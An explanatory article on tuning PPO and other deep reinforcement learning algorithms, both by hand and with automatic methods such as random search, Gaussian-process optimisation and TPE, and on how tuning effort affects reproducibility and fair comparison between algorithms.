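# Hand-tuned and automatic hyperparameter tuning in deep reinforcement learning, and what each does to reproducibility and fair comparison

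## What has to be tuned in PPO, and what a comparison of algorithms measures

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, without a fixed set of labelled examples. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights. Hyperparameters are quantities that this training does not adjust, such as the size of each weight update or the amount of experience to collect between updates. A configuration is one complete choice of values for them. In hand tuning, a person decides which configurations to try. In automatic tuning, an algorithm decides, within ranges and a budget that a person has set. The same learning algorithm can master a task under one configuration and fail at it under another, so how researchers choose configurations affects whether others can repeat a result, and whether a reported win of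 one algorithm over another reflects the algorithms or the effort spent tuning them.

Much of the evidence concerns Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In the release notes for *PufferLib 3.0*, an open-source training library, PufferAI calls PPO probably the most widely used algorithm of its kind. PPO also remains a reference point for training language models. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes PPO's objective as its background.

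### Agents, environments and returns

An environment is a program that simulates a task, such as an Atari game or a walking robot. At each timestep *t*, the agent observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The policy $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, and its return is the total reward the agent collects.

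PPO also trains a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the reward still to come from state *s* if the agent follows its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. A training run starts from random weights and lasts for a fixed number of timesteps, often one million for simulated robots. Its score is usually the average return, either over the whole run or over the final episodes.

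### The PPO update, step by step

PPO alternates between collecting experience and learning from it. During collection, the current policy acts in *N* parallel copies of the environment for *T* timesteps each, where *T* is the rollout length. This produces a batch of *N* × *T* transitions. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues used 8 environments and 128 steps, which gives a batch of 1,024.

Next, PPO estimates the advantage of every action in the batch, using a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed. The building block is the error of the value function over a single step:

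$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive $\delta_t$ means that the action turned out better than the value network had predicted. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these errors with shrinking weights, and PPO stops the sum where the rollout stops:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. Rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away hardly count, which is about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 33 at γ = 0.97. The second parameter, λ, sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. At λ = 0 only $\delta_t$ remains, which has little noise but carries over every mistake of the value network. At λ = 1 the estimate relies mainly on the rewards received, which vary a lot between episodes. With the common values of 0.99 and 0.95, errors fade out after roughly 17 steps. In the 2015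 experiments, which used an older update rule, intermediate values of both parameters gave the best results. For balancing a pole, these were γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99, and they were somewhat higher for a walking biped.

The third step changes the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

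$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

If the clip range ε is 0.2 and an action had a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective until the action is 1.2 times as likely as before, after which the objective stays flat. If an earlier adjustment lowered the probability instead, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient raises it again. The full objective also subtracts the value network's squared error times a value coefficient, and adds the policy's entropy (its randomness) times an entropy coefficient.

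PPO then shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. The learning rate scales the step, and gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. After several passes over the batch, called epochs, the agent discards the data and collects more. On the robot tasks, each batch has 2,048 transitions, split into minibatches of 64 and reused for 10 epochs. That gives 320 gradient steps per batch, and a run of a million timesteps has about 490 batches.

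PPO needs clipping because it reuses data this heavily. Schulman and colleagues trained PPO variants on seven robot tasks with three random seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws). They normalised the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. A clip range of 0.1 scored 0.76, 0.2 scored 0.82 and 0.3 scored 0.70. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, which was below zero only because of one task, HalfCheetah.

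### What each hyperparameter does

The table lists each hyperparameter with the step it belongs to. The values come from the 2017 paper, except for the gradient threshold and the use of a single environment for the robot tasks, which come from the code that OpenAI released. The table gives no value coefficient for the robot tasks, because PPO trains two separate networks on them and the coefficient has no role. The symptoms are based on practical advice from PufferAI and from Raffin's *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025), and on how the update works in general.

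| Hyperparameter | Robots / Atari | Step it controls | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | 1 / 8 | Collecting | Slow training in hours | At a fixed batch size, short fragments and worse estimates |
| Rollout length | 2,048 / 128 | Collecting | Biased advantage estimates | Few updates for the same experience |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 / 0.99 | Advantages | Agent ignores delayed rewards | Noisy estimates |
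| λ | 0.95 / 0.95 | Advantages | Value network's mistakes enter the update | Noisy estimates |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 / 0.1, falling to 0 | Objective | Small changes per batch; some runs learn well, then diverge | Policy moves too far from its data and can collapse |
| Value coefficient | none / 1 | Objective | Value estimates lag behind the policy | Value error dominates the shared layers |
| Entropy coefficient | 0 / 0.01 | Objective | Agent may stop exploring early | Policy stays close to random |
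| Learning rate | 0.0003 / 0.00025, falling to 0 | Gradient step | Learning takes very long | Unstable training, numerical failure |
| Minibatch size | 64 / 256 | Gradient step | Noisy gradients | Few steps per epoch |
| Gradient threshold | 0.5 / 0.5 | Gradient step | Very small steps | An outsized gradient can undo earlier learning |
| Epochs | 10 / 3 | Reusing the batch | Wasted experience | Policy drifts away from the data |

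Some of these hyperparameters matter more than others. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks, varying over 50 design choices in thematic groups. The learning rate, γ and the number of transitions per batch had strong effects, and adding parallel environments cut performance sharply on some tasks. Gradient clipping gave a small gain whatever the threshold, larger minibatches did no visible harm, and an entropy bonus did not help on most tasks. A clip range of 0.2 or 0.3 did reasonably well on every task, but 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some.

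Later work strengthens the case for tuning the minor hyperparameters. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied eleven PPO hyperparameters across simple control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots, with five seeds per setting, and ran similar sweeps for two other algorithms. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. The clip range, which researchers rarely tune, could decide whether an agent succeeded on the robot task Ant. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in each environment, but which ones differed between environments.

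The two studies also differ on interactions between hyperparameters. Andrychowicz and colleagues warned that changing one choice at a time can mislead, because settings such as the learning rate and the minibatch size depend on each other. Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions, but they checked this on only two small tasks, Pendulum and Acrobot, so the warning still stands for harder ones. Testing every combination of three values for each of the eleven rows in the table would take 177,147 runs, even with one seed each.

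### How the number of hyperparameters has grown

Two other algorithms appear often in this research. Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns the value of each action in each state and usually takes the highest-valued one, so it has no separate policy network. It trains on samples from a large store of past experience. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) also trains from such a store, but it learns a policy network as well as action values and rewards the policy for staying random.

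Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms, excluding those for network architecture. Q-learning, the 1989 ancestor of DQN, has 3. DQN has 16, and Rainbow, a 2017 extension of it, has 25. PPO has 24, SAC has 22, and DreamerV3, a 2023 method that learns a model of its environment, has 41.

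The counts are rough. They come from the tables in the original papers where possible, and otherwise from the documentation of popular implementations. PPO's 24 hyperparameters include 11 carried over from an older method, A3C, and one of those is an update rate for a target network, which PPO doesn't have. The trend is still clear without that item. Six of the 24 are more telling because they govern details of the released code that the 2017 paper never describes: a limit on changes to the value function, a scaling factor for rewards, and two bounds each on rewards and observations.

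### What a published score belongs to

A score for "PPO" therefore depends on much more than the equations above. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm together with a configuration a "fully-specified algorithm" and compares it to a subspecies of laboratory rat. Each training run produces one individual. Individuals differ because their networks start from different random weights and because each one sees a different stream of experience. Differences in experience compound, since an agent generates its own training data and a poor start leads to poor data. A claim about a fully-specified algorithm thus needs many runs.

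The configuration alone can account for a large gap in performance. Raffin ran PPO with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, on Pendulum, a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum and balances it. After 100,000 timesteps the average return was about −1,000, while a good agent gets about −200. With a different rollout length, γ, learning rate and network activation function, PPO reached about −200 in 40,000 timesteps.

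PPO's performance also depends on details of its code. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, and traced most of PPO's advantage to details that appear only in the implementation or as side remarks. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists such details. One is a small stability constant in the Adam optimiser, which OpenAI's code fixes at 0.00001, a thousand times the default in the PyTorch library. The PPO paper does not mention this constant, and the code offers no option to change it. Some settings that the paper does state also differ from the code. For Atari, the paper gives 3 epochs and a clip range that shrinks to zero, while the defaults in a later version of OpenAI's code are 4 epochs and a constant clip range.

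The ICLR Blog Track post also gathers published PPO scores. On the Atari game Breakout, the original paper reported 274.8, a 2018 revision of OpenAI's own code scored 114.3, and the final version scored 409.3. On HalfCheetah, Stable-Baselines3 reported 5,819 after one million timesteps, and another library, CleanRL, reported about 1,683 after two million. The HalfCheetah runs also used different versions of the environment and only one or two seeds, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the code. They do show that the name "PPO" leaves much of an experiment unspecified.

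The way researchers reduce a training run to one score can also change which algorithm wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games and ACER, one of the other two, won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

### Repeating a result, obtaining it independently, comparing fairly

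Someone who doubts a published score can check whether it repeats by rerunning the original code with the original configuration. The rerun needs new seeds to show whether the first runs were lucky, because reusing the same seeds shows little beyond the code working as before.

A more demanding check is to write a new implementation from the published description and see whether the finding holds. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, call the first check repeatability when the original team does it, and the second independent reproducibility. Other authors swap these terms or use them interchangeably, and a review that the paper cites found 34 definitions and no agreed one. The paper also cites an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, which succeeded for 63.5% of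 them.

The materials shared with a paper limit which checks are possible. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) treats a text description alone as the minimal case, and for PPO such a description omits settings like Adam's constant. A second team that copies the published configuration tests only that configuration. To test the claim that a given amount of tuning leads to a given score, the team must also repeat the search, which requires a record of how the search went.

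Fairness is a separate matter because it concerns the relation between two scores. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) advises researchers to tune the baseline, the existing algorithm that a new one has to beat, as much as possible. Researchers must still decide how much tuning each algorithm gets and whether its configuration may change between environments. Per-environment tuning gives each algorithm its best configuration for every task, so the comparison measures what an algorithm can reach with a specialist's attention. A cross-environment setting keeps one configuration for all tasks, so the comparison measures how well an algorithm performs without task-specific tuning. Adkins and colleagues call the gap between an algorithm's scores under these two rules its hyperparameter sensitivity.

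A result can pass both checks and still mislead. According to Raffin, SAC solves Pendulum in 5,000 timesteps. Suppose a paper compares SAC with PPO on this task and leaves PPO at its library defaults. Anyone who reran the code would again find PPO stuck near −1,000, and a careful reimplementation with the same settings would probably give the same result. The paper would be right that SAC learns faster here, but it would be wrong to conclude that PPO cannot learn the task.

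## How researchers tune by hand

Hand tuning usually starts from an existing configuration, such as the library defaults PPO was using when it failed on Pendulum. A researcher copies a configuration from a library or an earlier paper, trains an agent and looks at the learning curve, which plots the return against the number of timesteps. If the agent learns badly, the researcher changes one value and trains again, or tries every combination in a small grid of values. The search ends when the curve looks good enough or time runs out.

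### Inherited values

Researchers can avoid tuning runs by copying a configuration that someone has already tuned for the same algorithm and task. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, used copied values for 14 of their 19 environments. They compared agents trained with PPO, SAC and similar algorithms with PromptPO, in which a language model writes a policy as a Python program and revises it after feedback on the returns. For six simulated-robot tasks, they took the values from the RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of tuned configurations for Stable-Baselines3. For the other eight, they followed earlier papers.

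Copied values can fail under conditions other than those they were chosen for. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, found this when testing CPPO, a variant of PPO that learns to reach goals without a reward function. They wanted to use published configurations for the algorithms they compared it with, but some tasks had none, and for others the published values did not reach the published performance on their benchmark. In both cases they ran a new automatic sweep for each task.

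To keep the comparison fair, they gave every algorithm the same rollout length, batch size and number of parallel environments. This may have added to the trouble, because a learning rate chosen for one batch size may not suit another.

Hyperparameter values do sometimes carry over from one environment to another. PufferLib's developers used to run a sweep of about 200 experiments on each environment in their own collection to get good baselines. According to PufferAI's release notes for version 3.0, that changed when they replaced the Adam optimiser with a newer one, Muon. The hyperparameters they then found for Breakout also worked on nearly every other environment in the collection. Those environments share a library and a training program, so this is only weak evidence that values can be copied between laboratories.

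### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

If the copied values work poorly, the simplest remedy is to change one and keep the rest. The researcher trains a few agents with each of several values for that hyperparameter and compares the results. Researchers usually start with the learning rate. PufferAI's quickstart guide recommends sweeping it every time and ranks it with γ and λ as the most important hyperparameters.

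Patterson and colleagues describe how to do this well. A common choice for a learning rate is a range of powers of two. The researcher trains several agents at each value and plots the average score against the value, which gives a sensitivity curve. Testing eight values with ten seeds each takes 80 runs. If the curve forms a U when lower scores are better, or an arch when higher scores are better, the range probably includes the best value. If the best score is at one end, the range was too narrow and the researcher should extend it. If the curve has a sharp peak, the researcher should test more values around it, because the algorithm may look sensitive only because the tested values are too far apart.

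The curve also shows how performance changes away from the best value. If λ = 0.9 scores best on some task, the same sweep might show that runs diverge when λ is close to 1, or that performance drops steeply outside a narrow range. Either result suggests that the algorithm will be hard to tune on the next task.

On the tasks that Eimer and colleagues swept, scores mostly changed gradually from one hyperparameter value to the next. Good configurations tended to learn quickly, and bad ones tended to decay soon after training began. So, at least on these tasks, a person can often abandon a bad value early by watching its learning curve, and guess from a few runs which direction to move in.

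The method's weakness is that it explores only settings near its starting point. In *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients*, Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2026) used it to check whether tuning could fix PPO's poor performance. Their own algorithm, Hybrid Policy Optimization, trains a policy partly by differentiating through the simulator. In one of their test problems, a retailer must decide when to order and how much of each product to buy. They measured how many policy updates each algorithm needed to get within 10% of the best result.

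Their baseline PPO used a learning rate of 0.0001, an entropy coefficient of 0.5 and 5 epochs. They plotted five variants around it:

- an entropy coefficient of 0.01;
- 10 epochs;
- a learning rate of 0.001;
- extra epochs for only the part of the policy that decides whether to order;
- those extra epochs together with the higher learning rate.

Alvo and colleagues also tried a single epoch, which never reached the target. The baseline was the strongest version of PPO for most numbers of products, and the new method beat every version. They concluded that the method's advantage is robust to tuning.

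Five variants are weak evidence for that conclusion. They include a tenfold higher learning rate but no lower one, and they all keep the same γ, λ and clip range. Patterson and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a learning rule with a momentum of 0.9 diverges on one seed after another. Adding more seeds would not show what happens at 0.99 or 0.1. To show that an algorithm fails under every setting, a researcher has to sweep a dense set of values.

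Alvo and colleagues' measurements of the gradients themselves are better evidence for their position. They computed pairs of independent estimates of the kind of gradient PPO relies on, each from 512 simulated trajectories. With more than three products, the two estimates in a pair pointed in almost unrelated directions. Noise that large would probably slow PPO at any learning rate.

### Rules of thumb

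Some values can come from knowledge of the task before any run. PufferAI's guide derives γ from how far ahead the agent needs to look. In Pong, a couple of seconds is enough. At 15 frames a second, two seconds are 30 steps. The guide sets the horizon, 1/(1−γ), to 30:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.97$$

It then puts λ a little below γ, at 0.95.

With these values, a reward two seconds (30 steps) away counts for about 40% of an immediate one, because 0.97^30 ≈ 0.40. At the common default of γ = 0.99, it would count for 74%, and the horizon would be 100 steps, or almost seven seconds. The product of γ and λ is about 0.92, so the one-step errors in the advantage estimate fade out over roughly 13 steps, less than a second of play.

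The γ this rule gives also depends on the frame rate. If the same game ran at 60 frames a second, two seconds would be 120 steps and the rule would give γ = 0.992. Anyone who copies 0.97 from a paper without checking the frame rate may get an agent that looks only half a second ahead.

PufferAI presents the rule as a starting point, to be followed by an automated sweep. Tuned values can differ greatly from what intuition about the task suggests. *Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena, 2025) lists PPO values taken from the Zoo for two simulated robots, Walker2D and Humanoid. Both tasks reward a two-legged robot for moving forward without falling over, but γ is 0.99 for Walker2D and 0.95 for Humanoid, which correspond to horizons of 100 and 20 steps.

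Other rules in the guide follow from the hardware. For fast environments with small networks, PufferAI runs 4,096 environments in parallel for 128 steps each. This gives a batch of 524,288 transitions, 256 times as large as the one in OpenAI's robot experiments. A minibatch is a quarter of the batch, if that fits into the graphics card's memory. One epoch is enough when the simulator is fast, because new experience takes almost no time to collect, and three or four make sense when it is slow.

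PufferAI also leaves the clip range at 0.1 or 0.2 and advises against sweeping it, because runs with low values can diverge. This is a sensible way to avoid low values, but it can also rule out good ones. Eimer and colleagues found that the clip range was the most important PPO hyperparameter on Pendulum, and the Zoo's tuned value is 0.1 for Walker2D and 0.3 for Humanoid.

### Are two or three hyperparameters enough?

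Researchers who tune by hand rarely vary every hyperparameter. Eimer and colleagues note that many papers tune only two or three, including the original PPO paper and OpenAI's report on its Dota 2 agents. They tested this practice with one-at-a-time sweeps of eleven hyperparameters for PPO, eight for DQN and seven for SAC.

The worst value almost never came close to the best, and the median value scored within 20% of the best in only 13 of the 126 cases. The median result is stronger evidence, because any wide enough range contains a terrible value that a competent person would never choose. Five seeds per value are too few to trust any single comparison, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by noise.

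The most important hyperparameters changed with the environment, so a short, fixed list can miss them. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot, the clip range on Pendulum and λ on MiniGrid's grid worlds. A researcher who always tunes the learning rate and the entropy coefficient would have missed the most important one on Pendulum and MiniGrid.

Another experiment in the same paper partly supports the habit. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum with three automatic tuners, each given a budget of ten full training runs. The tuners searched over the learning rate alone, three hyperparameters, or the full set. In five of the six pairings of tuner and task, searching the full set did no better than searching the learning rate alone. On Acrobot, random search reached an average cost of 78 with the learning rate alone and 83 with all eleven hyperparameters (lower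 is better). On Pendulum the costs were 89 and 144, with large differences between repetitions.

Acrobot and Pendulum are small tasks, and ten runs are few for exploring eleven dimensions. With so few runs, tuning a short list of hyperparameters can be the better choice, provided it includes the one that matters. But in a new environment, nobody knows which one that is before trying. Eimer and colleagues themselves recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible.

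### Why grids cannot keep up

A grid search tries every combination of the chosen values, so unlike a one-at-a-time sweep it can find values that work only together. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used one for PPO on NoiseWorld, a set of randomly generated boards on which an agent must reach a goal by crossing cells with unknown effects. They chose three values each for the learning rate, clip range, minibatch size and number of epochs, which makes 81 configurations. With three seeds each, that took 243 runs per board, or 1,215 for the five boards.

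Even this grid left out λ, γ and the entropy coefficient. λ was the most important PPO hyperparameter on MiniGrid, which also consists of grid worlds that the agent must explore. On two of the five NoiseWorld boards, no method found a near-optimal policy. A wider grid might have changed that, but adding these three hyperparameters at three values each would have multiplied the number of runs by 27.

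The table shows how the number of runs grows with the number of hyperparameters when each has three values. The one-at-a-time column assumes that the sweeps share one central configuration.

| Hyperparameters varied | Configurations, one at a time | Configurations, full grid | Runs for the full grid with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 405 |
| 7 | 15 | 2,187 | 10,935 |
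| 11 | 23 | 177,147 | 885,735 |

Osman and colleagues report that one training run took between 10 minutes and 2 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, the grid for seven hyperparameters with five seeds would take one card between 76 days and two and a half years. The one-at-a-time sweep would take between half a day and about six days.

Grids also waste runs. If only one of the seven hyperparameters matters on a task, the grid tests just three values of it, each in 729 configurations that differ only in the other six hyperparameters. The researcher learns about as much from all 2,187 configurations as from three.

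### What a person can do that a search cannot

The most important advantage of hand tuning may be that it helps researchers find bugs. Reinforcement learning code often fails without an error message. PufferAI describes environments that broke because someone had forgotten about a wrapper, a layer of code that alters what passes between the agent and the environment, and others that passed their data in the wrong form. An automatic tuner that receives only a final score cannot distinguish such a bug from a poor configuration, and it may use its whole compute budget searching for values that compensate for the bug. A person who looks at the learning curve and watches the agent play might notice it.

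PufferAI built a set of small test environments, each of which checks for a common mistake in the code and takes about 30 seconds to train on. In one, the agent sees a short series of binary tokens and must repeat it after a pause, which it can't do if the network's memory is broken. In another, the agent must guess a fixed binary sequence. PufferAI warns users not to raise the entropy coefficient in that test above what they would use on their real task, since the test is meant to show whether the agent explores enough under realistic values.

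Knowledge of the task also saves runs. The horizon calculation for Pong replaces a sweep over γ with a line of arithmetic. Such savings matter most when each run takes a lot of compute. PufferLib's fastest environments allow hundreds of experiments per graphics card per day, so researchers have little reason to limit them. If a single run takes days on a large cluster, even a grid of nine configurations may be too many to run, and an experienced person's guess may be the only practical method.

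Finally, tuning by hand can teach the researcher why a setting works. Patterson and colleagues argue that experiments should aim to understand an algorithm's properties, and the sensitivity curve helps with that more than a single winning configuration does. The researcher needs careful sweeps with enough seeds to learn this, because a better curve from one seed mostly reflects that seed rather than the changed value.

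### Searches that nobody can repeat

Hand tuning mainly causes problems for other people. According to Eimer and colleagues, most papers report only the final hyperparameters or a grid sweep, and they rarely report which seeds the tuning used. If a paper gives only the final values, a reader cannot tell whether the search took five attempts or five hundred. A grid search can be described far more precisely than two weeks of trying settings and looking at curves. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill state which four hyperparameters they varied, how many values and seeds they used, and how they picked the winner.

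The outcome also depends on who does the tuning. PufferAI's guide criticizes papers in which one algorithm beats another by 20% when hyperparameters alone can make a threefold difference. These figures are a practitioner's rough estimate, but if they are close to right, a more skilled tuner could reverse many published rankings.

Patterson and colleagues call one form of this problem the designer's curse, in which authors know their own method well and give its rivals less care. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. Someone who has worked on a new algorithm for months knows which of its hyperparameters matter, which ranges are safe and what a failing run looks like. Much of that knowledge comes from runs on the same benchmark tasks used in the paper, and no one counts those runs as tuning. The author adds the rival algorithm at the end of the project, with its library's default values.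 Its tuning also tends to stop early, because an author has little reason to keep improving a baseline that the new method already beats.

Recent papers differ widely in how they tune, though a handful of examples cannot show how common each practice is. Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena tuned only their own method, GPPO, which replaces PPO's neural networks with Gaussian processes, models that also estimate their uncertainty. They ran 25 trials of automatic tuning for GPPO, 16 of them random, and used the Zoo's values for PPO. Those values are much better than the defaults because someone had tuned them for each robot, but nobody searched again under the new experiment's conditions.

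On Walker2D, GPPO reached a return of about 2,525 and PPO about 742, with three runs each. On Humanoid, PPO did better, 350 to 248, so GPPO's extra tuning did not guarantee a higher return. Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena acknowledge that the differences depend on the choice of hyperparameters, and they present the results mainly as evidence that GPPO can compete with PPO. The Walker2D result supports that claim, but it does not show how GPPO would compare with PPO if PPO had also received 25 tuning trials.

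In the NoiseWorld experiments, the baselines were tuned unequally. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tried 81 configurations of PPO per board, but they disclose that they ran QR-DQN, a relative of DQN that learns the whole distribution of returns, with library defaults because compute and time were short. They compare PromptPO with whichever reinforcement learning algorithm did best on each board, so a poorly tuned QR-DQN can only make the comparison easier for PromptPO. The effect may be small, since PPO was tuned.

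Osman and colleagues re-tuned baselines where the published values were missing or had failed, and they put the specifications of all their sweeps on the project's website. For CPPO, they kept γ, the clip range, the learning rates and the number of epochs the same across all 14 tasks with discrete actions. CPPO still beat the earlier goal-reaching methods on four of the five groups of tasks. On the fifth, single-agent robot tasks, an earlier method running with published values scored 0.92 against CPPO's 0.81.

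## How automatic tuners choose what to try next

An algorithm chose the configurations for CPPO and GPPO. An automatic tuner needs a search space, a tuning budget and a way to score each trial. It proposes a configuration, the researcher's code trains an agent with it and returns a score, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The output is the incumbent, the best configuration found so far.

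A tuner works only with configurations and scores, so the same program can tune PPO, SAC or an image classifier. Tuners differ mainly in how they pick the next configuration and how long they train each one. Those below return a single fixed configuration, whereas population-based methods change hyperparameters while the agents train.

For example, in the search that fixed PPO on Pendulum, Raffin varied four hyperparameters: the learning rate between 0.00003 and 0.003, γ between 0.97 and 0.9999, the rollout length over powers of two from 32 to 4,096, and the activation function between two options. Each trial trained an agent for 40,000 timesteps and scored it by its average return over a set of test episodes. Optuna, an open-source tuning library, finished 21 trials in two minutes. The best scored −198, with a rollout length of 256, γ = 0.971 and a learning rate of 0.0015.

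### Random search

Random search draws each configuration independently from the search space, trains each one for the full run and keeps the best. It avoids the main waste of grid search, which is testing the same values of an important hyperparameter repeatedly. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, while nine random draws test nine.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with grid search on networks that classify images. With seven hyperparameters, eight random trials did as well as or better than earlier grid searches that had used about 100 trials on average. Random search did well because only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered on any data set, and which ones mattered varied between data sets. These networks learned from fixed labelled data, so their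 scores are less noisy than those of reinforcement learning agents. The explanation also applies to reinforcement learning, though, because Eimer and colleagues found that PPO has one or two dominant hyperparameters, which change with the environment.

A short calculation gives the number of trials needed. Call the best 5% of the search space the target. A random draw misses it with probability 0.95, and *T* independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95 to the power *T*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

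$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^T$$

For *T* = 59 this is 95.1%. The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, so 59 trials give the same probability for seven hyperparameters as for eleven. A grid with three values for each of seven hyperparameters takes 2,187 trials.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, because even the best 5% of configurations may be poor if the search ranges are bad. Each hyperparameter that matters also multiplies the number of trials needed, because it shrinks the region of good configurations, while those that don't matter add no trials. If two hyperparameters matter and each has to fall in the right quarter of its range, a sixteenth of the space is good, and 47 trials give a 95% chance of a hit. If four matter in this way, the good region shrinks to one part in 256, and the same chance takes 766 trials.

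Eimer and colleagues gave their tuners a budget of ten full runs on the small tasks. Ten configurations sampled at random have only a 40% chance of including one from the best 5%. Even if a tuner tries one of these, it may not select it, because with one seed per trial a good configuration can score badly and a mediocre one can score best.

Random search is also easy to run and to repeat. The trials do not depend on each other, so a researcher can run them all at once, add more later or drop those that crashed. Another team can regenerate the same list of configurations from the search space and one random seed. The drawback is that random search does not use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, and a configuration whose learning curve is flat from the start still gets a full run.

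### Predicting which configurations will score well

Model-based tuners, also known as Bayesian optimisation, use the finished trials to predict the scores of untried configurations. Many of them use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations get similar scores. A kernel function measures the similarity. For a single hyperparameter with values *a* and *b*, Bergstra and Bengio used

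$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a-b}{l}\right)^2\right)$$

The length scale *l* controls how far from a trial its result is still informative. If the score changes quickly with the learning rate, that hyperparameter's length scale is short, and a trial at 0.001 gives little information about the score at 0.0001. Fitting the model selects the length scales that best explain the scores so far. The model then predicts a mean and a spread for each candidate, and the spread grows with distance from the configurations already tried.

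An acquisition function turns the mean and the spread into one number that ranks the candidates. The most common choice is expected improvement. If $S(x)$ is the uncertain score of configuration *x* and $y^*$ is the incumbent's score, it is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; S(x) - y^*)\right]$$

Suppose the incumbent scores 0.80. The model predicts 0.82 for candidate A, which lies close to the incumbent, with a spread of 0.01. For candidate B, in a region with few trials, it predicts 0.75 with a spread of 0.15. A has a 98% chance of improving on the incumbent and B has a 37% chance, but B could improve on it by much more. The expected improvement is 0.020 for A and 0.038 for B, so a tuner that maximizes expected improvement picks B. A tuner that ranked candidates by their probability of improvement would pick A.

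Gaussian processes work less well with many hyperparameters. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tune As You Scale* that large search spaces contain many regions with high uncertainty, so the acquisition function keeps choosing trials there. Noise is a further problem in reinforcement learning. A standard Gaussian process assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, but Eimer and colleagues found that scores varied most across seeds for middling configurations and less for the best and worst ones. The model will therefore underestimate the noise in some middling results.

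The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which Raffin used through Optuna, models the relation in the other direction. As *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, a Gaussian process models the score given the configuration, and TPE models which configurations turn up among the good trials and which among the rest. Bergstra and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), introduced it after finding that random search was unreliable for deep belief networks, an early type of deep network. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, lays out the steps:

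1. Run a few random trials. Raffin used five.
2. Sort all finished trials by score and split them into a good group and the rest. The 2011 version put the top 15% in the good group.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers the search space. To do this, place a small bell curve on every configuration in the group, and add one broad curve that covers the whole space.
4. Draw candidates from the good group's density and compute a ratio for each, the good group's density divided by the density of the rest.
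5. Train the candidate with the highest ratio, add its score to the list and return to step 2.

After 40 trials, for example, the good group has 6 trials and the other group has 34. Suppose 4 trials in each group used a learning rate between 0.001 and 0.002. Ignoring the smoothing, the ratio for that range is (4/6) / (4/34), or about 5.7. If another range holds 1 good trial and 20 of the others, its ratio is about 0.3, so TPE will rarely sample it again.

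The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is named for a kind of search space it can handle, in which some hyperparameters exist only if another has a certain value. For instance, a two-layer network has no dropout rate for a third layer.

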